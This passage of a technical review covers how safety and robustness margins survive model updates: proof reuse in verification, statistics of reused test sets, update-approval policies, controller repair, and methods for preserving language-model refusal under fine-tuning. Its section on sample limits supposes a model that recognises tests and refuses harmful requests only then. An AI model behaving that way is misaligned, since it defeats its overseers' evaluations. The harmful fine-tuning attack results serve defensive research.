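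The match rate depends on how many neurons stay in one state. A template must leave a neuron undecided if any of the proofs it covers does. If different stickers affect different neurons, a template wide enough for all of them becomes too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues compared networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six ways, and found that the potential for reuse varied widely. Their tool, which decides where to put templates and whether to use any, was on average only 1.13 times faster than the earlier technique. Changing the training method during retraining could therefore make templates useless even if the network is just as accurate.

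### When the old work is no use

When IVAN was tested on large updates, with random changes of 10%, reusing the old tree slowed the verifier on four of the five networks because it started from poor splits. The developer loses time but can switch to an ordinary proof. Differential verification stops working once the possible change exceeds the old margin, even if the new network is safe.

A new architecture limits proof reuse more severely, because the branches of a proof tree refer to particular neurons that have no counterpart in a network with different layers. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that incremental verification generally assumes the same architecture and similar parameters. Incremental smoothing is an exception in principle, because it relies on how often two classifiers disagree, which can be measured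 whatever their architectures.

Changing the specification causes different problems. If the developer now allows larger changes to the input, an old margin doesn't cover the added inputs. An old tree can still be a valid starting point, but its splits were chosen to prove a different specification.

A proof is much easier to redo when the input set is narrowed and the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records each combination of neuron states in which it has ruled out a counterexample. These combinations stay free of counterexamples when the input set is narrowed, so the verifier can skip them in later proofs. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Skipping them is unsafe after an update, because the new network may have a counterexample in one of them.

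The method can still help after an update, when the developer measures the new version's input margin by testing one perturbation size after another. Elsaleh and colleagues did this for 1,000 digits on a fixed network with two layers of 256 neurons, to a precision of 0.001. Learned conflicts cut the average time from 316 seconds to 234, but the verifier finished within the time limit for only 185 digits, up from 160.

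Exact verification is still limited to small networks. The largest network in IVAN's experiments had 9,508 neurons, and reuse made IVAN's proofs about two to three times faster after quantisation. That speedup is too small to make exact verification feasible for a language model with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network, so it can handle much larger classifiers, but its guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy inputs, not to a single run of the updated network.

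## What can testing establish when a model is updated again and again?

Exact verification is infeasible for large models, so their developers rely mostly on tests. They run a new version on a set of examples and take the share of failures as an estimate of how often it will fail in use. Statistical bounds limit how wrong that estimate can be, but the bounds weaken when developers reuse the same examples for one version after another.

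### Twenty versions and one test set

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all inputs, and on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ test cases sampled independently from those inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test makes the model look better than it is by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(p - \hat p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side can be at most $\delta = 0.05$. With a tolerance of one percentage point, solving for $n$ gives

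$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 14{,}979 .$$

A developer needs about 15,000 test cases to show that the failure rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

The inequality covers every possible failure rate, so it requires more test cases than necessary when failures are rare. If no case fails, far fewer are needed, as with disagreements between two smoothed classifiers. For example, 299 consecutive passes are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

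Suppose the developer tests 20 versions on the same cases. The chance that at least one of the 20 results is misleading is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). If the developer fixed all 20 versions in advance, allowing each a $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ chance of a misleading result keeps the total at or below 5%. This requires $(\ln 400)/0.0002 \approx 29{,}957$ cases, only twice as many as for one version, because the required number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

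The calculation changes if the developer sees whether each version passed before building the next. The second version can then be either of two, depending on the first result, the third can be any of four, and the twentieth any of $2^{19}$. The developer builds only 20 of them, but the test cases influence which 20, so the union bound has to cover every version that the developer might have built. There are $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{19} = 2^{20} - 1$ of these, just over a million, and

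$$n = \frac{\ln(20 \times 2^{20})}{0.0002} \approx 84{,}293 .$$

That is still far fewer than the 600,000 or so needed for a fresh test set of 29,957 cases for each version.

Feedback from a test set can help a developer raise the test score without improving performance on new questions. Suppose 501 programs each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, and the developer learns only whether each program got at least half right. The best program will score about 55% by luck. If the developer reverses the answers of every program that failed and takes a majority vote of all 501, the vote scores about 71% on the test set but 50% on new questions. The union bound for that much feedback allows an error of 42 points, twice the 21-point gap in this example, so it is pessimistic, but not extremely so.

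### From a bound to a release test

Software teams commonly use continuous integration, in which a server automatically tests every change and accepts or rejects it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents such a system for learned models. Its users write a condition in terms of the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ between them. They also specify a tolerance, a confidence level and the number of versions to test. The system calculates how many labelled examples are needed and alerts users when the test set has reached its limit and must be replaced. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments.

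Suppose the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of one point. The condition holds if the measured gain is above three points and fails if it is below one. In between, the result is unknown, and the team decides beforehand whether to accept or reject the model in that case.

Renggli and colleagues also describe a way to give developers some feedback without needing as much test data as full feedback requires. The system tells developers when a version fails, but retires the test set as soon as one passes. While a set is in use, every earlier version tested on it must have failed, so each round has only one possible next version. The same counting method works for a team that retires the set at the second or third pass. For 20 versions, a one-point tolerance and 95% confidence, the method gives the following results.

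| When the team retires the test set | Versions the bound must cover | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| At the first pass | 20 | 30,000 |
| At the second pass | 210 | 41,700 |
| At the third pass | 1,350 | 51,000 |
| After 20 versions, however many pass | 1,048,575 | 84,300 |

Retiring the test set the first time an update passes works well when updates rarely pass. A team whose updates usually pass would need a new set of 30,000 cases for almost every update.

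Comparing the old and new models on the same inputs reduces labelling further. To test 32 versions for a gain in accuracy, with a one-point tolerance and 99.99% confidence, the basic method needs 267,385 labelled examples if the developers fix the versions in advance and 641,684 if they see each result before making the next version. If the two models differ on at most 10% of predictions, the difference in accuracy varies much less from sample to sample, and the method needs only about 29,000 and 67,000 examples. The team can also skip labelling the examples on which the models agree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that this leaves 2,188 labels per new version, or about three hours' work. However, their formula treats the version as the only one tested. Keeping the overall confidence at 99.99% over 32 versions with feedback would take about 6,800 labels per version.

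The system was tested on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. Hoeffding's bound alone would have required 44,268 test cases, but the improved methods could work with the 5,509 available. Under each of three test conditions, the seventh model was the one the system finally accepted, which was consistent with the models' accuracies on the test data.

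### Giving developers less information

Competition organisers face the same problem, since participants can submit hundreds of entries and adjust each one in response to the last score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point on a 100-point scale, the displayed score can improve at most 100 times, however many entries someone submits. The number of possible histories therefore grows much more slowly than it would if every entry produced a new pass or fail.

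*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives the required number of test cases as roughly $M/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $M$ is the number of accounts one participant controls and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With one account and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about a million test cases. The Ladder is therefore of little use to a team with 20 versions and becomes useful only with hundreds or more.

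The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), also withholds information. A developer asks for a model's average score. If the averages on the training data and the hidden test data are close, the developer gets the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the developer gets the hidden average with random noise added. Only these overfitted cases use up the test set. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of such cases a test set can handle grows with the square of the set's size.

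*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) addresses the tree of possible model versions. Successive versions share much of their training data, so their test results tend to be right or wrong together. A correction that accounts for this can be less severe than the union bound.

### Ten small losses

A model can deteriorate over many updates if each is compared only with the previous version, even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a model is 90% accurate and the team accepts any update that loses no more than one point against the previous version. The first update may be 89% accurate, the second 88% and the tenth 80%, and all would pass. If the team instead compares each update with the original, no accepted update can fall below 89%. A fixed baseline limits the total loss in the same way that it recovered some of the update budget for feedback controllers.

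Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. A company may get a new drug approved by showing that it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the losses add up. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points on either measure and improved at least one.

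In their first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable, but after two updates both measures were worse. In the second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the number of versions includes the first.

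| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Worsening proposals: versions approved | Final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: versions approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| The first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| (No updates allowed) | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |

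In the first simulation, comparing each new version with the previous one led to bio-creep, while comparing it with the first version prevented this. In the second simulation, comparing with the first version failed because that version was poor. Once the software had improved, almost any update still passed, and the gains were lost. In the 90% example, a version that reached 95% could be replaced by one at 89%.

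The policy in the third row prevents both problems. It tests a proposal against every approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. It also has an error budget, which requires the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to stay below 0.2. Each new test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after 15 rounds. Feng and colleagues developed a further version that gains extra budget whenever an update is clearly better than the best so far.

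Cautious policies reduce average performance when updates are good. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the approved version on both measures, the policy in the third row averaged 75.3% over the run, while comparing proposals with the previous version averaged 77.0% and accepting everything averaged 79.0%. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their two policies with error budgets cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggested that the answer may be to automate only part of the process, with experts thoroughly reviewing the software every couple of years and an automatic policy approving updates in between.

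The protection depends on a stable patient population. When the ranking of old and new models changed over time, the third policy finished at 63%, while the first version, left unchanged, would have finished at 77%. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was only about two points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the problem of changing populations.

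Comparisons with a fixed baseline also require a fixed way of scoring. Many teams now use one language model to grade another's answers, and they may update the grader too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared grader versions on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked out of 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 shifted the marks by 133 points, and replacing one version of Amazon's Nova Lite with the next shifted them by 125 points in the opposite direction. A team that compares a new model's marks with stored marks from an old grader could mistake such a shift for an improvement or decline in the model. Running the baseline version again and scoring it with the new grader avoids this.

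### Testing that can stop at any time

Hoeffding's bound assumes the team chooses the number of test cases in advance. Teams that watch results arrive from live traffic tend to stop when the results look convincing. If they keep repeating an ordinary 5% test as results arrive, they will eventually find a "significant" difference between two equally good models.

Anytime-valid tests remain valid no matter when the team stops testing. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains them as betting. Suppose a sceptic claims that the new version is no better than the old. This means that, among cases where exactly one version is right, the new one is right at most half the time. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fifth of their current total on the new version in each such case. The total is multiplied by 1.2 when the new version is right and by 0.8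 when the old one is. If the sceptic is correct, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every case and reject the sceptic's claim as soon as it reaches 20. If the new version is right in 70% of the cases where exactly one version is right, reaching 20 units takes about 50 such cases.

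*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) combines this kind of test with paired comparisons to reduce labelling. If two classifiers give different answers on 0.6% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and no labels are needed to establish this. When disagreement is more common, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed data, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. Where labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The method is less suited to chatbots because two versions rarely answer in exactly the same words, and the guarantees don't cover open-ended answers that need a judge.

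The error budget can also cover an unlimited series of updates if each gets a smaller share than the last. For example, the team could allow the $k$th update an error chance of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, which adds up to 5% over all updates. Under Hoeffding's bound, the tenth update then needs 2.6 times as many cases as a single test, and the hundredth needs 4.1 times as many. *SGM* (2025) uses this kind of shared budget to limit the chance that a self-modifying system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement.

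These guarantees still depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that anytime-valid detectors, replayed on real forecasting data, raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the complete system on clean data and publishing how often it raises an alarm.

### No alarm does not mean no harm

A test can limit false alarms or harmful releases, and teams easily confuse the two. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test that uses hundreds of prompts to detect changes in toxicity or translation quality after fine-tuning. The test tightly controls the false alarm rate, but if it detects no change, the model may be unchanged or there may not be enough data yet.

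In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update evaluated on 32 slices, such as languages or customer groups, with 512 examples in each. In one slice the true loss was 2.2 points, above the allowed 2. A rule that released the update unless there was statistically significant evidence of harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence that every slice was within the limit released it in 2.6%. The first rule became more lenient with more slices, because avoiding false alarms across all of them requires stronger evidence of harm in each.

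The loss in this example is barely over the limit, where harm is hardest to detect. But the first rule also does badly with large losses if the data are noisy. In a second example, the true loss is 20 points, the limit is 5 and the standard error is 10. The first rule releases the update 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

Under the second rule, the team keeps the old version whenever the evidence is insufficient, which can be often. In experiments with images of digits, Zhang, Wu and Qian kept the old model in every run because they had too few examples to certify a new one, even when the new one had higher average accuracy.

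### Losses hidden by an average

Testing each group of users separately matters because an average can hide a serious loss. If 2% of users write in a particular language and an update raises their failure rate from 5% to 45%, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points, so the update would pass a test with a one-point tolerance.

The same thing happens with single inputs, and it affects robustness as well as accuracy. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, as if one were an update of the other. They attacked 2,000 test images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Even when the new model was more robust on average, the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one on about 2% to 6%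 of the images. The input margin of those images in the new model was therefore below 8/255.

In one update, the share of images on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net reduction of 18 images. The attack stopped working on 144 images and began working on 126 others. The update therefore reduced security for anyone who relied on one of those 126, even though the developer could honestly describe it as an improvement.

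Angioni and colleagues tried to reduce these losses with robustness-congruent adversarial training. They fine-tuned the new model on attacked images with a loss function that rewarded correct labels, closeness to the new model's original outputs, and agreement with the old model's outputs on images where the old model had withstood the attack. They tested the method on ten updates that improved both accuracy and robustness, chosen because they made the most images newly vulnerable.

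On average, the share of images that the old model classified correctly but the new one misclassified fell by one percentage point. The share of newly vulnerable images fell by only 0.18 points, from 4.93% to 4.75%, or about four images in 2,000, and it rose in three of the ten updates. An earlier method, which preserves the old model's correct answers but does not train on attacked images, raised this share by 11 points. So the new method mostly avoids the damage that ordinary fine-tuning would do to robustness, but it hardly repairs the losses caused by replacing the model.

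After an update, language models also fail some questions that they previously answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds no universal signal that predicts which questions these will be in tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. A developer who cares about particular inputs therefore has to run both versions on those inputs and compare the results one by one.

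### What a sample leaves out

A robustness margin depends on the worst input, which a random sample can miss even if it represents the inputs it came from. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, 15,000 random test cases will miss the problem 98.5% of the time, but an attacker looking for that request may find it quickly.

Sampling can support a claim about margins if each test measures a margin. Suppose a verifier proves that 60% of 15,000 randomly chosen images keep their label under changes of up to 8/255. By Hoeffding's bound, at least 59% of all images from the same source have a margin of at least 8/255, with 95% confidence. If the developer uses an attack instead of a verifier, the 60% is only an upper estimate. Neither result applies to images from another source.

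Tests of one version also provide little evidence about the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers state how often a run of their training recipe produces a model that fails its requirements. If 59 independent runs all produce acceptable models, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs will fail. For a large model, 59 training runs would be very expensive, and the claim holds only while the recipe and the source of the data stay the same.

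Finally, all these calculations assume that a model responds to a test case as it would to the same request in use. A language model that can tell the two apart might refuse harmful requests during testing and comply with them in use. Adding more test cases of the same kind would then make the developer more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

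## How is a margin restored after an update has reduced it?

When a test or proof shows that an update has reduced a margin too far, developers can repair the new version, return to the old one, or keep the new one running with a safer fallback. Repair is easiest to reason about when developers know which parameter values are acceptable, because they can then move the new parameters to the nearest acceptable values.

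Retraining raised the dish motor's gain parameter $k$ from 0.5 to 1.2. Its disk margin, which allows gain and phase to vary together, fell to 0.24, below the 0.353 that Junnarkar and colleagues require. Lowering $k$ to 0.948 raises the margin to 0.353. This is the smallest reduction that meets the requirement, and it keeps 64% of the increase made by retraining. An engineer can find this value by trial and error because there is only one parameter. A neural controller may have hundreds, and no simple formula describes which combinations of values meet the requirement.

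### Turning a margin into a matrix inequality

The disk-margin formula uses the loop's response to sine waves, but a neural network's response depends on the wave's amplitude. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore describe each difficult part of the loop by an inequality that its input and output always satisfy. For example, the output $w_k$ of a tanh or ReLU activation function always lies between zero and the input $v_k$, so $w_k(v_k - w_k) \ge 0$.

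They treat the modelling error as an unknown system with input $v_p$ and output $w_p$. For a disk margin $\alpha$, the only assumption is that its output never carries more than $\alpha^2$ times the energy of its input:

$$\int_0^T \left(\alpha^2 v_p^2 - w_p^2\right) dt \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T.$$

This is an integral quadratic constraint. It also allows errors that are nonlinear or change with time, so the certificate covers more than the classical disk margin does.

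The proof uses an energy-like Lyapunov function $V$, as the stability proofs for adaptive control do. Suppose there are positive numbers $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_k$ for which

$$\dot V + \lambda_p\left(\alpha^2 v_p^2 - w_p^2\right) + 2\lambda_k\, w_k(v_k - w_k) \le 0$$

whatever the state and the signals are. The added terms can never total less than zero over time, so $V$ can never rise above its starting value. Every term is a square or a product of two variables, so the condition is equivalent to saying that a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Engineers call this a matrix inequality.

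A plant with one state and a controller with one neuron are enough to show how it works. Let the plant be $\dot x = x + u$, which runs away if left alone, and the controller $u = -kx + c\tanh x$. With $V = x^2$ and no modelling error, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2(1-k) & c+\lambda_k \\ c+\lambda_k & -2\lambda_k \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $k > 1$, some $\lambda_k$ satisfies the inequality exactly when $k - c \ge 1$. This is because $\tanh x$ is close to $x$ near zero, so the controller's effective gain there is $k - c$, which must at least cancel the plant's own growth. Also requiring a disk margin of 0.353 raises the minimum $k - c$ to 1.43 for the values of $k$ used here, and 1.43 is also the gain factor that this disk margin guarantees.

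### The projection

Suppose the controller has $k = 3$ and $c = 1$, and a learning step raises $c$ to 2.2. This reduces $k - c$ from 2 to 0.8 and makes the loop unstable. The nearest acceptable controller has $k = 3.315$ and $c = 1.885$. The repair changes both parameters, although the learning step changed only $c$, and it keeps about three quarters of the learned increase in $c$.

For a larger network, a computer finds the repair by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints are matrix inequalities. If the controller is fixed, the search for $V$ and the multipliers $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_k$ is convex, so a solver can reliably find a proof of this form if there is one. Searching for the controller as well is much harder, because its weights multiply the unknown numbers in the proof. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables so that the problem is convex in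 everything except $\lambda_p$, which they hold fixed during the projection.

After each step of reinforcement learning, in which the controller adjusts its weights to earn a higher reward, the program searches for a proof that the new controller has the required margin. If it finds one, training continues. Otherwise, it projects the controller in the new variables, which gives a proof that holds for some controllers. It then keeps $V$ and the multipliers fixed and searches among those controllers for the one closest to what learning produced. This last step is needed because translating the projected variables back into weights gives a valid controller, but not necessarily the closest one.

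Holding part of the proof fixed shrinks the allowed region, so the repair may move the controller further than necessary. In the one-neuron example without modelling error, setting $\lambda_k = 2$ reduces the region to $k \ge 1 + (c+2)^2/8$, which touches the true boundary only at $c = 2$. However, the program looks for a new proof after every update, so, unlike the intersection of certified boxes, the allowed region does not shrink from one update to the next.

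### What the margin cost in reward

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible one-metre metal rod with a weight on top. The controller measured the position of the rod's tip and pushed the cart. It earned reward for keeping the rod still and using little force, to a maximum of 4,000 points over two seconds. The researchers trained each type of controller three times.

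| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained neural networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Neural network with projection | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

With the same guarantee, the neural network recovered half the reward that the linear controller lost. It also needed half the learning rate of the others, because training was otherwise unstable.

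The guarantee applies to a simpler plant than the simulated one. Training used the flexible rod, but the proof treats the rod as rigid. With the usual stiffness of steel and the article's other values, the rod resonates at about 244 radians per second, where the flexible plant responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid model. A disk margin of 0.353 covers gain changes of only a factor of 1.43. The controller may well react so weakly at that frequency that the resonance does no harm, but the certificate doesn't prove this. The simulation also capped the force at 20 newtons. If the controller commands 40, the cap halves the gain, which is also outside the disk.

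Network size also limits the method of Junnarkar and colleagues. Their network had 16 activation functions, and its matrix inequality has 22 rows. A network with 10,000 activation functions would need a matrix with more than 10,000 rows, and there could be 100 million weights between those functions alone. The method also needs a plant model, which can be inexact as long as its errors fit the constraint.

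### Controllers that are stable whatever they learn

Another approach avoids the need for repair by using a form of controller that stabilises the model for every setting of the controller's parameters. If the plant is already stable, the controller runs a copy of the plant's model $P$, subtracts the predicted output from the measured one, and passes the difference through a stable system $Q$. If the model is exact, the effects of the controller's own actions cancel out and the difference contains only disturbances. There is then no feedback loop that could become unstable, so training can change $Q$ freely as long as $Q$ stays stable. An unstable plant first needs an ordinary controller to stabilise it.

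Control engineers have long used this construction, the Youla parameterisation, with linear $Q$. *Learning Over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Manchester and colleagues, 2023) uses a kind of neural network for $Q$ that is stable for every choice of weights, so ordinary training needs no projection to keep it stable.

The stability guarantee does not cover the margin. If the real plant $P_{\text{true}}$ differs from the model $P$, the effects of the controller's actions no longer cancel exactly, and they return through a loop with gain $Q(P_{\text{true}} - P)$. The system is guaranteed to be stable if the magnitude of that gain is below one at every frequency. Suppose the model is $1/(s+1)$ and the real plant has an extra delay of 0.2 seconds. The magnitude of the difference between them never exceeds 0.189, so a constant $Q$ is safe up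 to 5.29, and the loop becomes unstable at 5.34.

If retraining raises $Q$ from 2 to 10, the controller still stabilises the model but makes the real plant unstable. Developers who use this approach therefore need to cap the gain of $Q$. Like the projection, the cap preserves a margin against model errors, and setting it requires an estimate of their size.

### Repairing language models without a proved set

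Researchers limit the damage an update does to refusal in a large language model by changing the direction of the update, the data used for it, or the model's sensitivity to small changes. They use these methods because nobody has a matrix inequality or a certified region big enough to project into for refusal.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) change the direction of each training step by removing the part that conflicts with refusal (*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise movement away from the direction in which the original safety training changed the model (*AsFT*). Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) leave out the training examples that would change the parameters most (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*). Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make refusal less sensitive to noise and quantisation (*Aligned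 but Fragile*).

| Method | Model and update | Attack success without it | With it | Task or general score without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing conflicts (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% | 68.1, 68.1 |
| Anchoring (Yang and colleagues) | LLaMA2-7B, news topics mixed with 0–20% harmful data | 21.5% | 4.1% | 83.3, 83.8 |
| Selecting examples (Bach and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, four harmless datasets in turn | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5, 46.4 |
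| Refinement (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, rounded to 4 bits after extra safety training | 25.0% | 17.7% | 54.5, 54.4 |

The groups used different requests and judges, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. No method reduced the task or general scores by more than about 0.1 points in these tests.

### Steering the update

At each step, Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient for the new task and a second gradient from a single safety example, a request to bypass safety checks followed by a refusal. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, training proceeds normally. If it is negative, the step would make the refusal less likely, so they remove the component of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient. For example, with a safety gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a task gradient of $(-3, 4)$, the inner product is −3. Removing the first component leaves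 $(0, 4)$, which still makes progress on the task and, to first order, does not change the likelihood of the refusal.

The method extracts about ten main directions from each layer's safety gradient, which is a matrix, and removes them from the task gradient. This adds about 28% to training time. Training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics this way raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered its attack success rate from 1.5% to zero. Mistral's attack success rate was 24.0% after training on harmful data, close to its original 23.6%, so the method preserved the limited safety that the model already had.

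The protection also lasted through longer training. With the best of four earlier methods, Llama's attack success rate on harmful data rose from 4.6% after five passes through the data to 26.4% after twenty. It stayed near zero under Zhang and colleagues' method.

They support this with a bound on how far the safety loss can rise. If every update is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient, the loss can rise only through curvature, by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. These rises can add up over many steps, so the bound gives an update budget, which lasts longer with smaller steps. But the method does not meet the bound's assumption. In Llama, the ten main directions contain about 85% of the safety gradient's squared length. The remaining part has $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the gradient's length, and updates can still conflict with it, which the bound does not account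 for. The bound also applies to the loss on refusal examples, which is only loosely related to the attack success rate.

Yang and colleagues use a fixed direction, the difference between the weights of the chat model and those of the base model it came from. Write $\Delta W$ for the update and $C_\perp$ for the operation that removes the part along this direction. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2 .$$

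Their reason is that models tolerate much larger changes along the safety-training direction than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The tolerated change was 13 times as large for LLaMA2-7B, 44 times for Qwen-2-7B and 67 times for Gemma-2-9B.

It is less clear that the method succeeds because of the direction chosen. If $C_\perp$ removes only one direction, the penalty applies to all the others, which is nearly the same as penalising any change. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only movement along the safety direction, and attack success stayed high, but restricting any one direction out of billions would probably do very little. Training with an ordinary penalty on the length of the update would show whether the choice of direction matters.

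They also point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the safety direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. This is weak evidence that harmful updates are unusual, because random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular too.

### Are there separate directions for safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea behind such methods on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took the difference between the chat model and the base model, as Yang and colleagues do, and extracted its main directions in each layer. They did the same for base models they had trained only on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions.

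Harmful and mathematical updates lay in these directions to the same extent. Per unit of length, changes in the main directions had more effect than changes in random ones, making mathematical updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the leading three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions. The difference is small, but it suggests that the main directions are no safer than random ones.

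A more practical test used mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Removing the main directions from the resulting update lowered harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but lowered mathematical accuracy faster. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply the ones in which any training has a large effect.

This directly challenges Yang and colleagues' explanation, because both groups use the same difference in weights, but it does not refute their measured results. Their penalty acts during training, so the optimiser can reach a different solution to the task, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues remove parts of a finished update. The two results are consistent if the penalty works mainly by keeping the update short.

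Ponkshe and colleagues' projection tests are a weaker challenge to Zhang and colleagues, because the tests used fixed directions, while Zhang and colleagues recompute the safety gradient at every step and remove it only when it conflicts with the task. But Zhang and colleagues also argue that safety occupies a small subspace, because ten directions contain 85% of a safety gradient in Llama and only 45% of a mathematical one. Part of this difference may come from the text of the examples, since refusals are short and use much the same words, while solutions to mathematical problems vary. Comparing refusals with other short, uniform answers would test this.

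Neither selecting examples nor refining the model with noise depends on a safety subspace, so the objection does not affect them.

### Choosing the data, or making the model less sensitive

Bach and colleagues use the length of each example's gradient to measure how strongly it would change the current parameters. They discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, then train on the 20% of each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The examples with the largest gradients tend to have very short answers, such as a single category. A chat model normally writes at length, so learning to answer in one word changes it a lot.

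They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order, and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages.

| Training data used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples near the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
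| Examples with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

For Llama, random selection accounts for almost half the improvement, and the choice of examples accounts for the rest. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients is safer still but lowers task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Limiting gradient length without leaving out any examples barely helped, with a rate of 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The selection method increases computation by 51%.

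Safety varied widely between stages. With median selection, the standard deviation for Llama was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average of 18.3%, so some intermediate versions must have been far less safe than the average suggests. A developer who releases a model after each stage needs the figure for that stage. All four datasets were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if an attacker deliberately writes harmful examples with moderate gradients.

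Liu and colleagues address updates that involve no new data. They took Llama 3 8B, gave it 100 steps of ordinary safety training, and found the layers in which noise or rounding damaged refusal most. Then they refined those layers using only the model's loss at pairs of nearby points:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v,$$

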